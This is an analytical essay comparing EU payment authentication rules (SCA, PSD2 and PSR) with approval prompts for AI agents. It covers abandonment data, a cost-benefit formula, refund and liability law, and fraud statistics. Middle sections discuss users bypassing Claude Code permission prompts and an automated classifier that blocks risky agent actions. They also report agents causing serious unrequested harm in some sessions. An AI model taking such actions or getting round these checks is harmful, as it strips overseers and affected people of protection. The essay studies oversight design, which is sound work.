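In the best-known forecast, the payment company Stripe and the research firm 451 Research predicted in 2019 that SCA would cost European businesses up to €57 billion in its first year, about 10% of online sales at the time. CMSPI, a payments consultancy, forecast losses of more than €100 billion in 2021 if merchants did not get more time to prepare, according to The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln*. It also expected the process to add one to two minutes to each checkout. EUbusiness reported that retailers lobbying for a delay in mid-2020 used a CMSPI estimate of €90 billion in lost sales.

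No later figure measures lost sales across Europe, so nobody can check these forecasts directly. People still cite the €57 billion forecast as if it were a measured result. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, puts it at the top of its 2026 study as losses "attributed to SCA friction".

The forecasts were probably too high, partly because issuers did not request SCA for every payment. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) shows that by April 2021, issuers in the median country were requesting it for 28% of online card payments. Even if a quarter of those payments had failed and no customer had tried again, the loss would have been 7% of online card payments. Some customers would have paid with another card or by bank transfer, so the loss in sales would have been smaller.

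### What companies measured

Jordaan's *Microsoft SCA Testing Results* describes one of the better early tests. Starting in September 2019, Microsoft sent a small random sample of its European customers' payments through 3-D Secure. Random selection matters because the company might otherwise have challenged only suspicious customers, who would fail more often. The sample included browser and Xbox console purchases, all made with Visa or Mastercard cards, and Microsoft requested no exemptions.

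Jordaan, a director at Microsoft, described the success rates as "low to very low" and said many customers left when challenged. Even successful challenges took a long time, especially on the console. He used these results to argue for delaying enforcement. Finextra's *Microsoft tests show SCA leads to checkout abandonment* dates them to nearly a year into the test, when many banks were not ready. Issuers in Spain, Portugal, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia had not yet enabled SCA, according to Out-Law's *E-commerce transactions stall when customers asked to authenticate*. The results therefore reflect the banks' lack of preparation more than how customers respond to a working system.

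According to Forter's *The real cost of 3DS authentication*, published shortly before the deadline, 3-D Secure reduced completed purchases by roughly 25% across Europe. Abandonment and failed challenges accounted for about four-fifths of the loss, and issuer refusals presumably for much of the rest. The loss in the United Kingdom was only 9%. At a later industry webinar, Amazon reported a UK abandonment rate of 3.7% and Microsoft reported 15%, so the kind of shop and customer made a large difference. In France and Spain, over 40% of customers abandoned the challenge.

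Customers also needed time to register. At the end of 2020, only 75% of card users in the EU had enrolled in an SCA method, rising to 82% by April 2021. The EBA believed that many of the others had not bought anything online in the past year, but any of them who tried to would have had no way to pass the challenge.

*How to Minimise the SCA Disruption and Increase Conversion Rates* (Ahmed, 2023) reports CMSPI's estimate that an average of 29% of European transactions were failing in September 2021. Ahmed, who works for Signifyd, another seller of fraud prevention, also cites Barclaycard figures of £130 million in lost sales, or more than 22,000 declined payments a day, in the rule's first month in the United Kingdom. These figures count declined payments, so a customer who was declined and then paid on a second attempt may still appear as a lost sale.

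More recent results are better, but still not good. In Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026*, customers passed 73% of European challenges in the first seven months of 2024 and 75% in the same months of 2025. Ravelin also sells fraud prevention, and its figures seem to include thieves, whom the challenge is supposed to stop. Forter tried to exclude thieves by counting only customers its own software had approved. In June 2026 data covering about 723,000 challenged payments, roughly one in six of these customers still failed the challenge or abandoned the payment.

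| Place and date | What the figure measures | Payments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2020 | Amazon and Microsoft payments sent through 3-D Secure (Forter) | About 25% |
| Europe, early 2021 | Mastercard payments that failed at the challenge (EMA) | 22% in browsers, up to 53% in apps |
| Europe, September 2021 | All failed transactions, estimated by CMSPI (Ahmed) | 29% |
| Europe, January to July 2025 | Unsuccessful challenges (Ravelin) | 25% |
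| Europe, June 2026 | Challenged customers whom Forter trusted (Forter) | About 17% |

The rows measure different things, so the table does not show a steady improvement. Almost all the sources sell something marketed as reducing these losses. The EBA's readiness report could have included an independent figure, but it covers enrolment, compliance and fraud, not abandonment.

### From text codes to banking apps

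In Forter's 2026 data, 16.2% of trusted customers in France and 20.0% in Spain failed or abandoned authentication. Even allowing for the different samples, this is a large improvement on the abandonment rates of over 40% that Amazon and Microsoft reported. The rate was higher in Germany, at 24.5%, and lowest in the United Kingdom, at 6.9%.

British banks had an extra year to prepare, and many used it to replace text codes with requests in their apps. More than 75% of British challenges now go through a bank's app, mostly with a fingerprint or face, according to *The conversion paradox*, Batra and Blujdea's analysis of Stripe's payment data. Customers have fewer chances to make a mistake when they only have to touch a sensor than when they have to wait for a text and copy six digits.

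But an app doesn't guarantee a smooth challenge. Forter found that trusted customers dropped out 7 to 12 percentage points more often on phones than on computers. It blames older systems that send the customer from the shop to a separate bank page, which often fails to load properly on a phone. In Germany, 21.5% of trusted customers dropped out at the app-based bank N26, compared with 30.7% at the Sparkassen, the traditional savings banks. The difference fits Forter's explanation, although the banks also have different customers.

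None of these studies compares the same customers before and after a bank replaced text codes with an app. People were also getting used to SCA, and issuers were becoming more selective about whom to challenge. The switch to apps probably helped, but the data can't show by how much.

More challenges do not necessarily mean fewer completed purchases. Batra and Blujdea found that French issuers challenged customers about twice as often as issuers in the rest of the EEA and three times as often as British ones, yet French customers completed a high share of purchases. They suggest that customers were already used to typing a PIN because France adopted chip cards early. Selection could also explain part of the high completion rate, because an issuer that challenges nearly everyone will mostly challenge ordinary customers making ordinary purchases, and will therefore have a higher success rate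 than one that challenges only suspicious payments.

Batra and Blujdea also use Japan as evidence that a new rule need not hurt sales. Japan made 3-D Secure compulsory in April 2025, and businesses using Stripe then completed 93% of these payments on average. But 60% of payments involved no challenge. If all of those succeeded, the 7% of payments that failed would be about 17% of the challenged ones, close to Forter's European figure.

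### When a confirmation is worth its cost

A confirmation is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the time and useful actions it costs. As a formula, a person should confirm an action when:

p × L × d > c + a × B

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and d is the share of harmful actions that the confirmation stops. The cost of the person's time is c, the share of good actions that the confirmation prevents is a, and the value of a good action is B. B is usually less than the price of a purchase, because a customer who doesn't buy a €100 coat keeps the €100.

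Suppose a confirmation stops 70% of harmful actions, loses 3% of good ones and takes no time:

| | Small purchase | Large purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss if harmful (L) | €100 | €1,000 |
| Value if good (B) | €20 | €200 |
| Harm prevented (p × L × d) | €0.07 | €7 |
| Good actions lost (a × B) | €0.60 | €6 |

Confirming the small purchase costs over eight times what it saves, but confirming the large one is only just worth it. The person's time adds a further cost of about eight cents, for ten seconds at €30 an hour, which alone is more than the seven cents of harm prevented on the small purchase.

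The result for the large purchase is fragile. The confirmation is no longer worthwhile if it loses more than 3.5% of good actions or stops less than 60% of harmful ones. If people stopped only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the confirmation would prevent €1.36 of harm at the same €6 cost.

One in six trusted customers fails a challenge, but removing challenges doesn't recover all of those sales, partly because issuers refuse some payments that arrive without authentication. That is why the assumed loss of good actions is only 3%. Forter describes a travel company that cut its challenges from 100% of payments to 7% and completed 7% more purchases. The clothing retailer that reached a 93% exemption rate gained only 1.7%. Very roughly, the two merchants recovered between two and eight sales for every 100 challenges they avoided. Typical gains could well be smaller,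 since Forter chose both examples.

The share of legitimate actions lost also tends to rise with their value. In Forter's data, abandonment was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for payments above €100 than for low-value payments. Confirmation prevents the most harm on large payments, but it also costs shops the most there.

The formula leaves out the cost of building the system. The European Commission's *Report on the review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) cites a contractor's estimates that companies spent more than €5 billion introducing SCA and that SCA reduces fraud by almost €1 billion a year. At that rate, the investment takes more than five years to pay for itself, even if shops lose no sales. The Commission still decided to keep its approach because fraud had fallen and most users had become familiar with SCA.

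### AI users who switch off the prompts

Unlike shoppers, who can't turn off SCA, many users of AI agents can turn off approval prompts they dislike. The best data on this come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for approval of each sensitive action by default.

Anthropic studied how use of Claude Code changed with experience among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let it run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. In text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but acknowledges that some users may just have been changing the default to the setting they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually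 keen users, and may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise coding, because a programmer can usually correct the code afterwards. It would work less well for an email or a payment, because the agent may have sent it before the user notices a mistake.

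By mid-2026 many users were avoiding the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of active users had written rules to let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. For example, a user tired of approving Python scripts might allow every command that starts with "python", which would also let a script delete files or send data to a stranger without approval.

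A prompt that some people switch off protects less than its stop rate suggests:

overall stop rate = share of harmful actions that still trigger a prompt × d

If users stop 60% of the harmful actions they are asked to confirm, but a quarter of harmful actions happen in sessions without prompts, they stop 45% of harmful actions overall.

### Automated checks instead of prompts

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with an automated check called "auto mode". A separate model examines risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. Claude then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. In October,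 Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

The automated check also ignores very broad permission rules, such as the one for Python, so it restores some protection that users had removed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

The formula helps to explain the appeal. If the software did as well on the two purchases above as in the earlier tests by Anthropic, stopping 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of good ones, the results would be:

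| | Small purchase | Large purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by a person | €0.07 | €7 |
| Cost of asking a person | €0.60 | €6 |
| Harm prevented by software | €0.083 | €8.30 |
| Cost of wrong blocks by software | €0.08 | €0.80 |

The comparison is only illustrative, because the 83% comes from 52 coding actions, not purchases. It also leaves out the cost of running the software. On the other hand, wrongly blocking an action often loses less than the action's full value, because the agent can try another way.

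A human check is harder to justify once the software has removed most of the harm. For the large purchase, the software leaves €1.70 of expected harm. A person who stops 70% of that prevents about €1.20 of harm, but the check costs €6. Even if the person and the software made their mistakes independently, the possible loss would have to be around €5,000 instead of €1,000 for the human check to be worthwhile.

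Data from real use also favour the automated check, but less clearly. Anthropic looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people who chose auto mode may have had different tasks, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. This suggests that responding to prompts slows people's work, although keener users may have adopted auto mode first.

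Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI agent autonomy study Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's researchers argue against laws requiring human approval of every action, which they say would create friction without making agents safer. Such laws would create friction, but Anthropic's study is weak evidence that they wouldn't improve safety, because it shows how people supervise an agent, not how much harm follows when they stop approving its actions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent work without interruption.

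### If the law forbids switching off

France offers a partial test of what happens when people lose a way around a check. As its authorities lowered the limits on online payments outside 3-D Secure, the share of such payments fell by 22% in 2025, not counting merchant-initiated transactions. The OSMP gives this as one of three reasons for the 20% fall in the fraud rate for online card payments. Remote card payments still grew by about €22 billion that year, so shoppers did not abandon online shops in large numbers. But online shopping was growing anyway, so some sales may have been lost.

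A ban on switching off agents' prompts would probably achieve less. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions, 25 of them in sessions where the user has bypassed the prompts. If users checked no better than Anthropic's testers, restoring the prompts would stop one to four of those 25. The automated check from the same experiment would stop about 22. People who switched off the prompts are also unlikely to be the most attentive reviewers.

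A ban would also change how users show their dissatisfaction. When a payment challenge is badly designed, customers leave, shops complain and the issuer loses business. Visa began a programme in February 2020 to help issuers track and reduce abandonment. An annoyed user of an AI agent is more likely to press "approve" without reading. The agent's operator loses no business, and the approval looks like consent in its records. Other users would stop using agents for some tasks, or switch to open-source software from which they could remove the prompt themselves.

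The case for a ban is strongest where the user doesn't bear the loss. Someone who lets an agent reorganise their holiday photos without asking risks only their own photos, and can decide whether the prompts are worth the trouble. If the same person lets an agent email 5,000 customers, they save time, but much of the possible harm falls on the customers. The user may then switch off a confirmation that the formula would justify if it included everyone's losses.

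## Who bears the loss after a confirmed mistake

A confirmation that fails to stop a mistake can still change who pays for it. Under PSD2, a bank that skips SCA normally bears the loss if a thief made the payment, but a customer who authenticates a payment because of a scam often gets nothing back. AI agents raise the same problem, because the record of a user's approval is convenient evidence that the mistake was the user's fault.

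### Refunds and exceptions under PSD2

PSD2 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. A customer who reports an unauthorised payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest, should get a refund by the end of the next business day. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and tells the national authority.

Customers may still owe up to €50 if a thief used their lost or stolen card, unless they could not have noticed the theft beforehand. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent in protecting their credentials. The PSR text from the Council of the EU describes gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a PIN next to the card where anyone could read it.

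| What happened | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief pays, and the bank does not require SCA | The bank |
| A thief pays, and the merchant's side does not accept SCA | The merchant or its acquirer |
| A thief gets through SCA without gross negligence by the customer | The bank, apart from up to €50 |
| A thief gets through SCA because of the customer's gross negligence | The customer |
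| A scammer persuades the customer to make the payment | Usually the customer |

Banks and customers often disagree about gross negligence. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026), a press release, describes a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. Her bank called this gross negligence and refused to refund her. On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that a bank must refund the customer first. It can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove gross negligence.

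The EU court said banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence. Many Belgian banks had been doing the opposite, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026). The ruling may not help customers for long, because under the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence could take up to 15 business days to investigate before deciding on a refund.

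### What the bank gains from a confirmation

Making a company cover the fraud losses when it skips the check gives it a good incentive to use exemptions carefully. The PSR would strengthen this incentive by requiring an acquirer that applies an exemption to compensate the issuer for any resulting loss.

But the same rules can make SCA valuable to a bank even when it stops little fraud. Suppose thieves with stolen logins enter 100 payments of €1,000. Without SCA, the bank owes its customers €100,000. With SCA, 20 customers refuse and the thieves talk the other 80 into approving. If the bank treats those 80 payments as authorised, it loses nothing and its customers lose €80,000.

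Under PSD2, a bank's record that a payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. Article 55 of the PSR explicitly applies the same rule to strong customer authentication (SCA). It also requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, whereas PSD2 requires it to prove that the payment was authenticated.

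These rules help most when the thief entered the payment. They help less when the customer personally sent €4,000 to a "safe account", because that customer consented, although for a false reason. Under the PSR's recitals, courts should consider whether manipulation affected the consent, but it is left to them to decide when manipulation makes a payment unauthorised.

### Who paid in 2024

The EBA and ECB put losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024 at €2.2 billion, of which customers bore about 85%. Card fraud losses were €1.33 billion, of which customers bore 38%. The customer's payment company or others, such as the other party's payment company, bore the rest.

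Customers' share of credit transfer losses was about €1.87 billion, almost the same as the €1.85 billion that fraudsters took that year by manipulating payers. The two figures would be close if deceived customers rarely got refunds and other victims usually did. But the match is partly coincidence, because banks recover some stolen money and may record a loss in a later period than the fraud.

The 38% for cards is surprisingly high for a system that is supposed to refund most victims. The €50 that customers may owe could explain part of it, because the average fraudulent card payment was only €76.

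The share of losses that customers bear also depends heavily on where they live. Irish payment companies covered over 80% of card losses, while customers in Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia often bore more than 70%. For credit transfers, customers bore more than 80% of losses in all but six countries, one of which was Austria, where they bore about 59%. A few large cases can distort the figures for a small country.

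The EBA and ECB suggest that narrow national readings of "authorisation" and "gross negligence" may contribute to customers' high share of losses. For credit transfers, they say banks may be treating every payment made with SCA as authorised. They do not test this explanation against individual cases, but it fits the data well. In Belgium, a government commission found that, for phishing refunds, some banks set extra conditions that the law does not allow, according to The Brussels Times' *Banks called out for strict phishing refund laws* (2026).

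### Two ways to protect deceived customers

Britain has required banks to refund most victims of domestic transfer scams since 7 October 2024. The EU's agreed text is much narrower. Article 59 of the PSR covers consumers deceived by someone who impersonates their bank and uses its channels, for example by faking its phone number.

| | British rule | Article 59 of the PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and charities | Consumers |
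| Scams covered | Most domestic transfer scams | Impersonation of the customer's own bank |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 | None |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving banks, half each | The customer's bank |
| Customer's share | Up to £100 | None |
| Reasons to refuse | Fraud or too little caution | Fraud or gross negligence |
| Usual deadline | Five business days | 15 business days after notice and a police report |

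Article 59 would not cover a customer who pays a fake investment adviser or a stranger posing as a relative. In Britain, impersonation of banks and the police accounted for £55.5 million of the £576.4 million lost to payment scams in 2025, so a rule like Article 59 would have covered less than a tenth of those losses. Other parts of the PSR would help some of the remaining victims by requiring a bank to refund a payment if it went wrong because the bank failed to check the payee's name properly, or if the bank had good reason to suspect the payment but did not suspend it.

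The British limit was going to be £415,000, but the regulator lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit has had little effect, since it covers more than 95% of the money in eligible claims.

That figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. It found that the value of scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of all losses, up from 54%, but individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher share refunded, 88% (£316 million) by March 2026, because it counts only claims that qualify under the rule.

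The industry's own total for scam losses rose in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation, but many of the 2025 claims concern scams from before the rule. Frontier Economics explains that the industry counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and that victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them. These delays also mean that the evaluation cannot yet show whether the rule reduced investment scams.

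The best evidence that the rule itself helped comes from the banks that receive the stolen money, which previously had little reason to look for criminals among their own customers. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures might have improved somewhat anyway, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the rule.

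Banks' extra costs were between £44 million and £56 million a year, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. This comparison excludes refunds because they only move a loss from one party to another. International scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused that rise, and if slow-to-report scams fell as much as others, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

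### Whether refunds make customers careless

People who expect a refund have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The PSR's recitals give this and the cost to banks as reasons not to refund every fraud.

British data show no sign of it so far. Banks rejected about 3% of claims over the first 18 months because the customer had not been cautious enough, and 2% in early 2026. They rejected only 0.2% because the customer had invented the scam, although some banks suspect more such cases than they can prove.

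This is a weak test, however, because banks told Frontier Economics that the caution exception is hard to use, so customers could become less careful without banks rejecting many more claims. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, too few for it to have changed most people's behaviour. Carelessness could still grow as more people hear about refunds. But banks can become careless too when customers bear the losses, and the improvement at the worst British firms suggests that the banks' carelessness was the larger problem.

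### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish described a "moral crumple zone" as a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the nearest human protects the system and its maker.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, and Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family,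 but only the driver, who had the least influence over the car's design, faced criminal punishment.

Requiring office workers to confirm an AI's decisions could put them in a similar position. In PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026), a payment company's chief operating officer argues that a person should sign off an agent's decisions on large disputed card payments. Suppose an employee has to sign off 200 of these decisions a day and approves one that wrongly costs a shop €20,000. The shop would normally claim against the company, not the employee. But the log would show that the employee approved the decision without showing that they had only two minutes for each case.

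### What contracts and laws provide for approved actions

Providers' terms often put the risk on users whether or not they confirm an action. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for customers outside Europe require users to evaluate the software's output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. They limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone who pays $20 a month. Confirmation further strengthens the provider's position, because it shows that the user had a chance to object.

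Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would limit such arguments, because a user's consent could not waive an agent's duty of care. But the agent would also have a duty to follow the user's directions, and a provider could argue that an approval is a direction.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not negligent. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. If a defective agent deletes someone's family photos, the owner may be able to claim the cost of restoring them. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrong hotel booking, and a company cannot use it to claim for a deleted database.

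A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms, and under the directive's recitals a warning does not make a defective product safe. An approval prompt with the warning "this may delete files" should therefore not be a complete defence. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so the manufacturer could argue that an owner who approved the action shares the blame. Somebody else's approval would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner.

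### Whether a confirmation should ever shift liability

The case for shifting some liability to users is that they know things the provider does not. Suppose an agent clearly shows a non-refundable €400 hotel room for 12 May, and the user approves it but then remembers that the conference is on 19 May. The agent did what the user asked. If the provider had to pay, it would pass the cost on to more careful customers or stop offering non-refundable rooms.

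The argument against making users liable for actions they approve is that a provider could then avoid liability with a prompt that stops few errors. Suppose its agent would make 1,000 errors a year, each costing a user €100. Prompts would stop 14% of them, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Better software would stop 80% and cost €30,000. A provider that remains liable would avoid €80,000 of losses by buying the software, for a net saving of €50,000. If approval makes users liable instead, the provider would pay nothing for errors with the prompts alone, while users would still lose €86,000.

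The second argument is stronger for most agent errors, because the provider can correct a fault for all its users at once, while each user sees only a few requests. An approval should count against users only when the screen accurately showed the relevant fact and they could recognise the mistake more easily than the provider. The hotel date meets this test, but a false invoice or a misleading summary written by the agent does not. As in Article 55 of the PSR, the provider should have to prove its case with more than a record that the user clicked to approve.

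The law could also make users bear a small fixed share of the loss, like PSD2's €50, to give them some reason to read what they approve. Where a shop or platform could have recognised a suspicious order, it could share the loss with the agent's provider, as receiving banks do in Britain.

Europe's payment rules offer no guidance on users who switch off confirmation prompts, because bank customers cannot switch off SCA. Making those users bear every loss would be harsh if the provider had worn them down with needless requests. A fairer rule would hold them responsible only for risks that the provider had explained, and only if the provider's automated checks were still running.

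## How the payment rule was enforced, measured and revised

SCA became compulsory on 14 September 2019, but supervisors did not fully enforce it for online card purchases until the end of 2020 in the EU and March 2022 in the United Kingdom. By early 2022, deception already accounted for more than half of credit transfer fraud by value. Lawmakers have since agreed on further safeguards, most of which will not apply before 2028.

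### Why enforcement came late

The technical standards gave companies 18 months' notice. That was manageable for credit transfers, because one bank controls the whole process. An online card purchase works only if four parties are ready at once. The merchant's checkout has to start 3-D Secure, the acquirer has to support it, the issuer has to be able to send a challenge, and the customer must have registered a phone or app. If each were independently ready for 80% of purchases, only about 41% would go through.

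Merchants and card issuers needed compatible versions of the 3-D Secure protocol. The original version worked badly on phones and had no way to request the new exemptions. EMVCo did not publish version 2.2, which supported the exemptions better, until December 2018. A merchant that upgraded early gained little, since it would lose sales whenever an issuer was not ready. Financial supervisors had no direct power over merchants, because the duty to authenticate payments falls on payment companies.

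Supervisors could not change the date in the law, so they agreed not to penalise companies that were following a plan to introduce SCA. The United Kingdom first set a deadline of March 2021, then moved it to September 2021 and finally to March 2022.

The extra time helped, but a quarter of EU card users still had no SCA method when the deadline arrived. British banks used their longer delay partly to replace text codes with requests in their apps.

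The delay also let some fraud continue. The European card fraud rate fell from 0.036% in 2020 to 0.028% in 2021. If SCA caused the whole fall and would have worked equally well from September 2019, waiting until the end of 2020 cost roughly €500 million. The real cost was probably lower, because the pandemic and better card terminals also affected fraud. Microsoft's tests during the delay suggest that immediate enforcement would have blocked many genuine purchases.

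The same problem would arise if an AI law required an email provider or shop to hold an agent's action until the user approved it. The agent company, the provider or shop, and the user's device would need a common way to pass on the approval request. A legislator could start with payments, where much of this already exists, and add other actions once companies have tested them.

### What payment companies have to count

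Article 96(6) of PSD2 requires payment companies to report fraud statistics to their national authorities, which pass on the totals to the EBA and ECB. The directive sets a minimum of one report a year, but the detailed reporting rules require one every six months. To avoid duplicate reports, national central banks send one set of data to the ECB, which shares it with the EBA.

Companies count all payments as well as fraudulent ones, by number and by value. They also break the figures down by:

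- means of payment, and whether the customer paid remotely;
- whether SCA took place and, if not, which exemption or other reason applied;
- whether the payment stayed in the country, went elsewhere in the EEA or left it;
- how the fraudster carried out the fraud;
- who bore the loss.

The EBA and ECB acknowledge flaws in their figures. Coverage was incomplete before 2022, and the latest totals still omit Liechtenstein, Dutch direct debits, and Bulgarian credit transfers for late 2024. The Bulgarian transfers were left out because of an error large enough to make the charts hard to read. Companies have put some payments in the wrong category, and they can correct old figures later. A court ruling on what counts as e-money may also change published figures.

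Some fraud is difficult to define. A customer may ask for a refund of a direct debit because of fraud or because of a dispute with a gym. Under the EBA's guidelines, companies report refunds within eight weeks as fraud only if they know that fraud occurred. The amount of fraud reported therefore depends partly on how much companies know.

These flaws matter most for small differences. They could easily explain a change from 0.09% to 0.08% in the fraud rate for one exemption, but they are unlikely to explain why card payments leaving the EEA have many times more fraud than domestic ones.

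Article 82 of the Council of the EU's text of the PSR would also require companies to report how many fraudulent payments they refunded, how many refunds they refused, and why. The authorities could then check whether banks refuse refunds because they treat every payment made with SCA as authorised, whereas now the authorities can only suspect it.

### What an AI law would have to count

AI incident reports usually describe individual cases. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, but not to count everything their systems do. Without that count, nobody can calculate an incident rate. If reported incidents doubled from 300 to 600 in a year while agents' actions grew from 10 million to 100 million, the rate would fall from 30 incidents per million actions to six.

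A confirmation law could adapt most of the payment statistics:

| Payment statistics | Equivalent for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All payments, by type | All actions, by type | Defining one action |
| SCA, or the reason for skipping it | Human approval, or the reason for skipping it | Users may have switched off the prompts |
| Fraudulent payments | Harmful or unwanted actions | Users may not notice for months |
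| Value lost, and who bore the loss | Money, files or people affected, and who paid | No common unit |
| No equivalent | Requests that users refused | A refusal may only mean the user changed their mind |

The definition of an action could greatly change the reported error rate. An agent that books a hotel might click on 40 things before it pays. If one booking in 100 is wrong, an operator that counts bookings reports an error rate of 1%, but one that counts clicks reports 0.025%. The law would have to define an action before companies start collecting data.

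The law should also require both sides to report figures, as the rules for card payments do. Issuers and acquirers each report card fraud, although the EBA and ECB mainly use the issuers' figures, partly because they are of better quality. An email provider could report how many messages it received from each company's agents and how many complaints followed. A regulator would notice if an operator claimed to have sent far fewer messages.

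### What lawmakers added to confirmation

#### Payee name checks

A payee name check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. It became compulsory for euro-area banks in October 2025. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the customer the name on the account. The customer can still make the payment after a warning. The Council of the EU's text would extend the check to all credit transfers and require a refund if the bank applied it incorrectly and the money went to the wrong account as a result.

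The check gives the customer a fact that the fraudster did not supply. A false invoice from "Keller Plumbing" looks much less convincing when the bank reports that the account belongs to someone else. The check does not help if the customer meant to pay the account holder, such as an online seller who never sends the goods. A scammer can also invent a reason for the different name.

Portugal's central bank ran the check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief. That count of how often banks used the check doesn't measure how much fraud it stopped. The joint European fraud report can't measure this either, because its data end in 2024, before the duty began.

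The equivalent for an AI agent would be a fact from someone other than the agent or the person making the request. Before an agent emails a contract to a client, for example, the email provider could warn the user that they have never written to that address.

#### Monitoring by both banks

Under Article 83 of the PSR text, the payer's bank would have to check each payment for signs of fraud before sending the money, and the payee's bank would have to do the same before making it available. Both banks could use information such as the customer's payment history, the device used and known fraud patterns. They would also have to share information about customers they had good reason to suspect.

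A bank that skipped this monitoring would be liable for the customer's loss. The payer's bank would also have to refund a payment if it could not show that both banks had checked it, unless the customer had acted fraudulently. These rules would give banks a strong incentive to run the checks and keep records, but a weaker one to make the checks effective, since even a poor monitoring system produces records.

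The closest AI equivalent is an automated check before an agent acts, like the one that stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The payment text also requires a second check at the receiving end. Similarly, a shop could question an agent's order for 50 identical gift cards even if the agent's operator had found nothing wrong.

#### Spending limits and the four-hour delay

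The PSR text would require banks to let customers set a maximum for each payment or for a period, and banks could not change that limit on their own. A limit alone does little against a persuasive caller, who can ask the customer to raise it. The text therefore delays any increase made remotely. The delay is four hours unless the customer has chosen otherwise.

Suppose a customer has set a limit of €1,000 a day and a scammer wants €4,000:

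1. At 10:00 the customer tries to send the money. The bank refuses and explains how to change the limit.
2. At 10:05 the customer raises the limit in the app, and the bank immediately sends a notification.
3. The new limit takes effect at 14:05. If the scammer persuades the customer to switch off the delay, that change also takes four hours.
4. The scammer has to keep the customer convinced until the afternoon or settle for €1,000.

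The same delay would apply when someone activates a banking app remotely, unless they are a new customer opening an account through the app. The delay should make it harder for a thief to register their own phone and empty an account before the customer sees the notification.

Banks must offer a limit, but customers do not have to set one, and the four-hour delay on raising a limit does not protect those without one. Customers may also have switched off the delay months earlier. Four hours will rarely help someone who has trusted a fake investment adviser for weeks. Nobody has measured the effect of these PSR rules, because they do not apply yet. The British experiment with a "postpone" button suggests that time to reconsider can help, but its participants chose whether to wait.

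A similar delay could apply when a user gives an agent more power, for instance by raising its budget or letting it contact new people. This would be less annoying than delaying every action, but still a nuisance for someone who needs a hotel room tonight, so users would want to be able to raise some limits in advance.

#### Actions that users can undo

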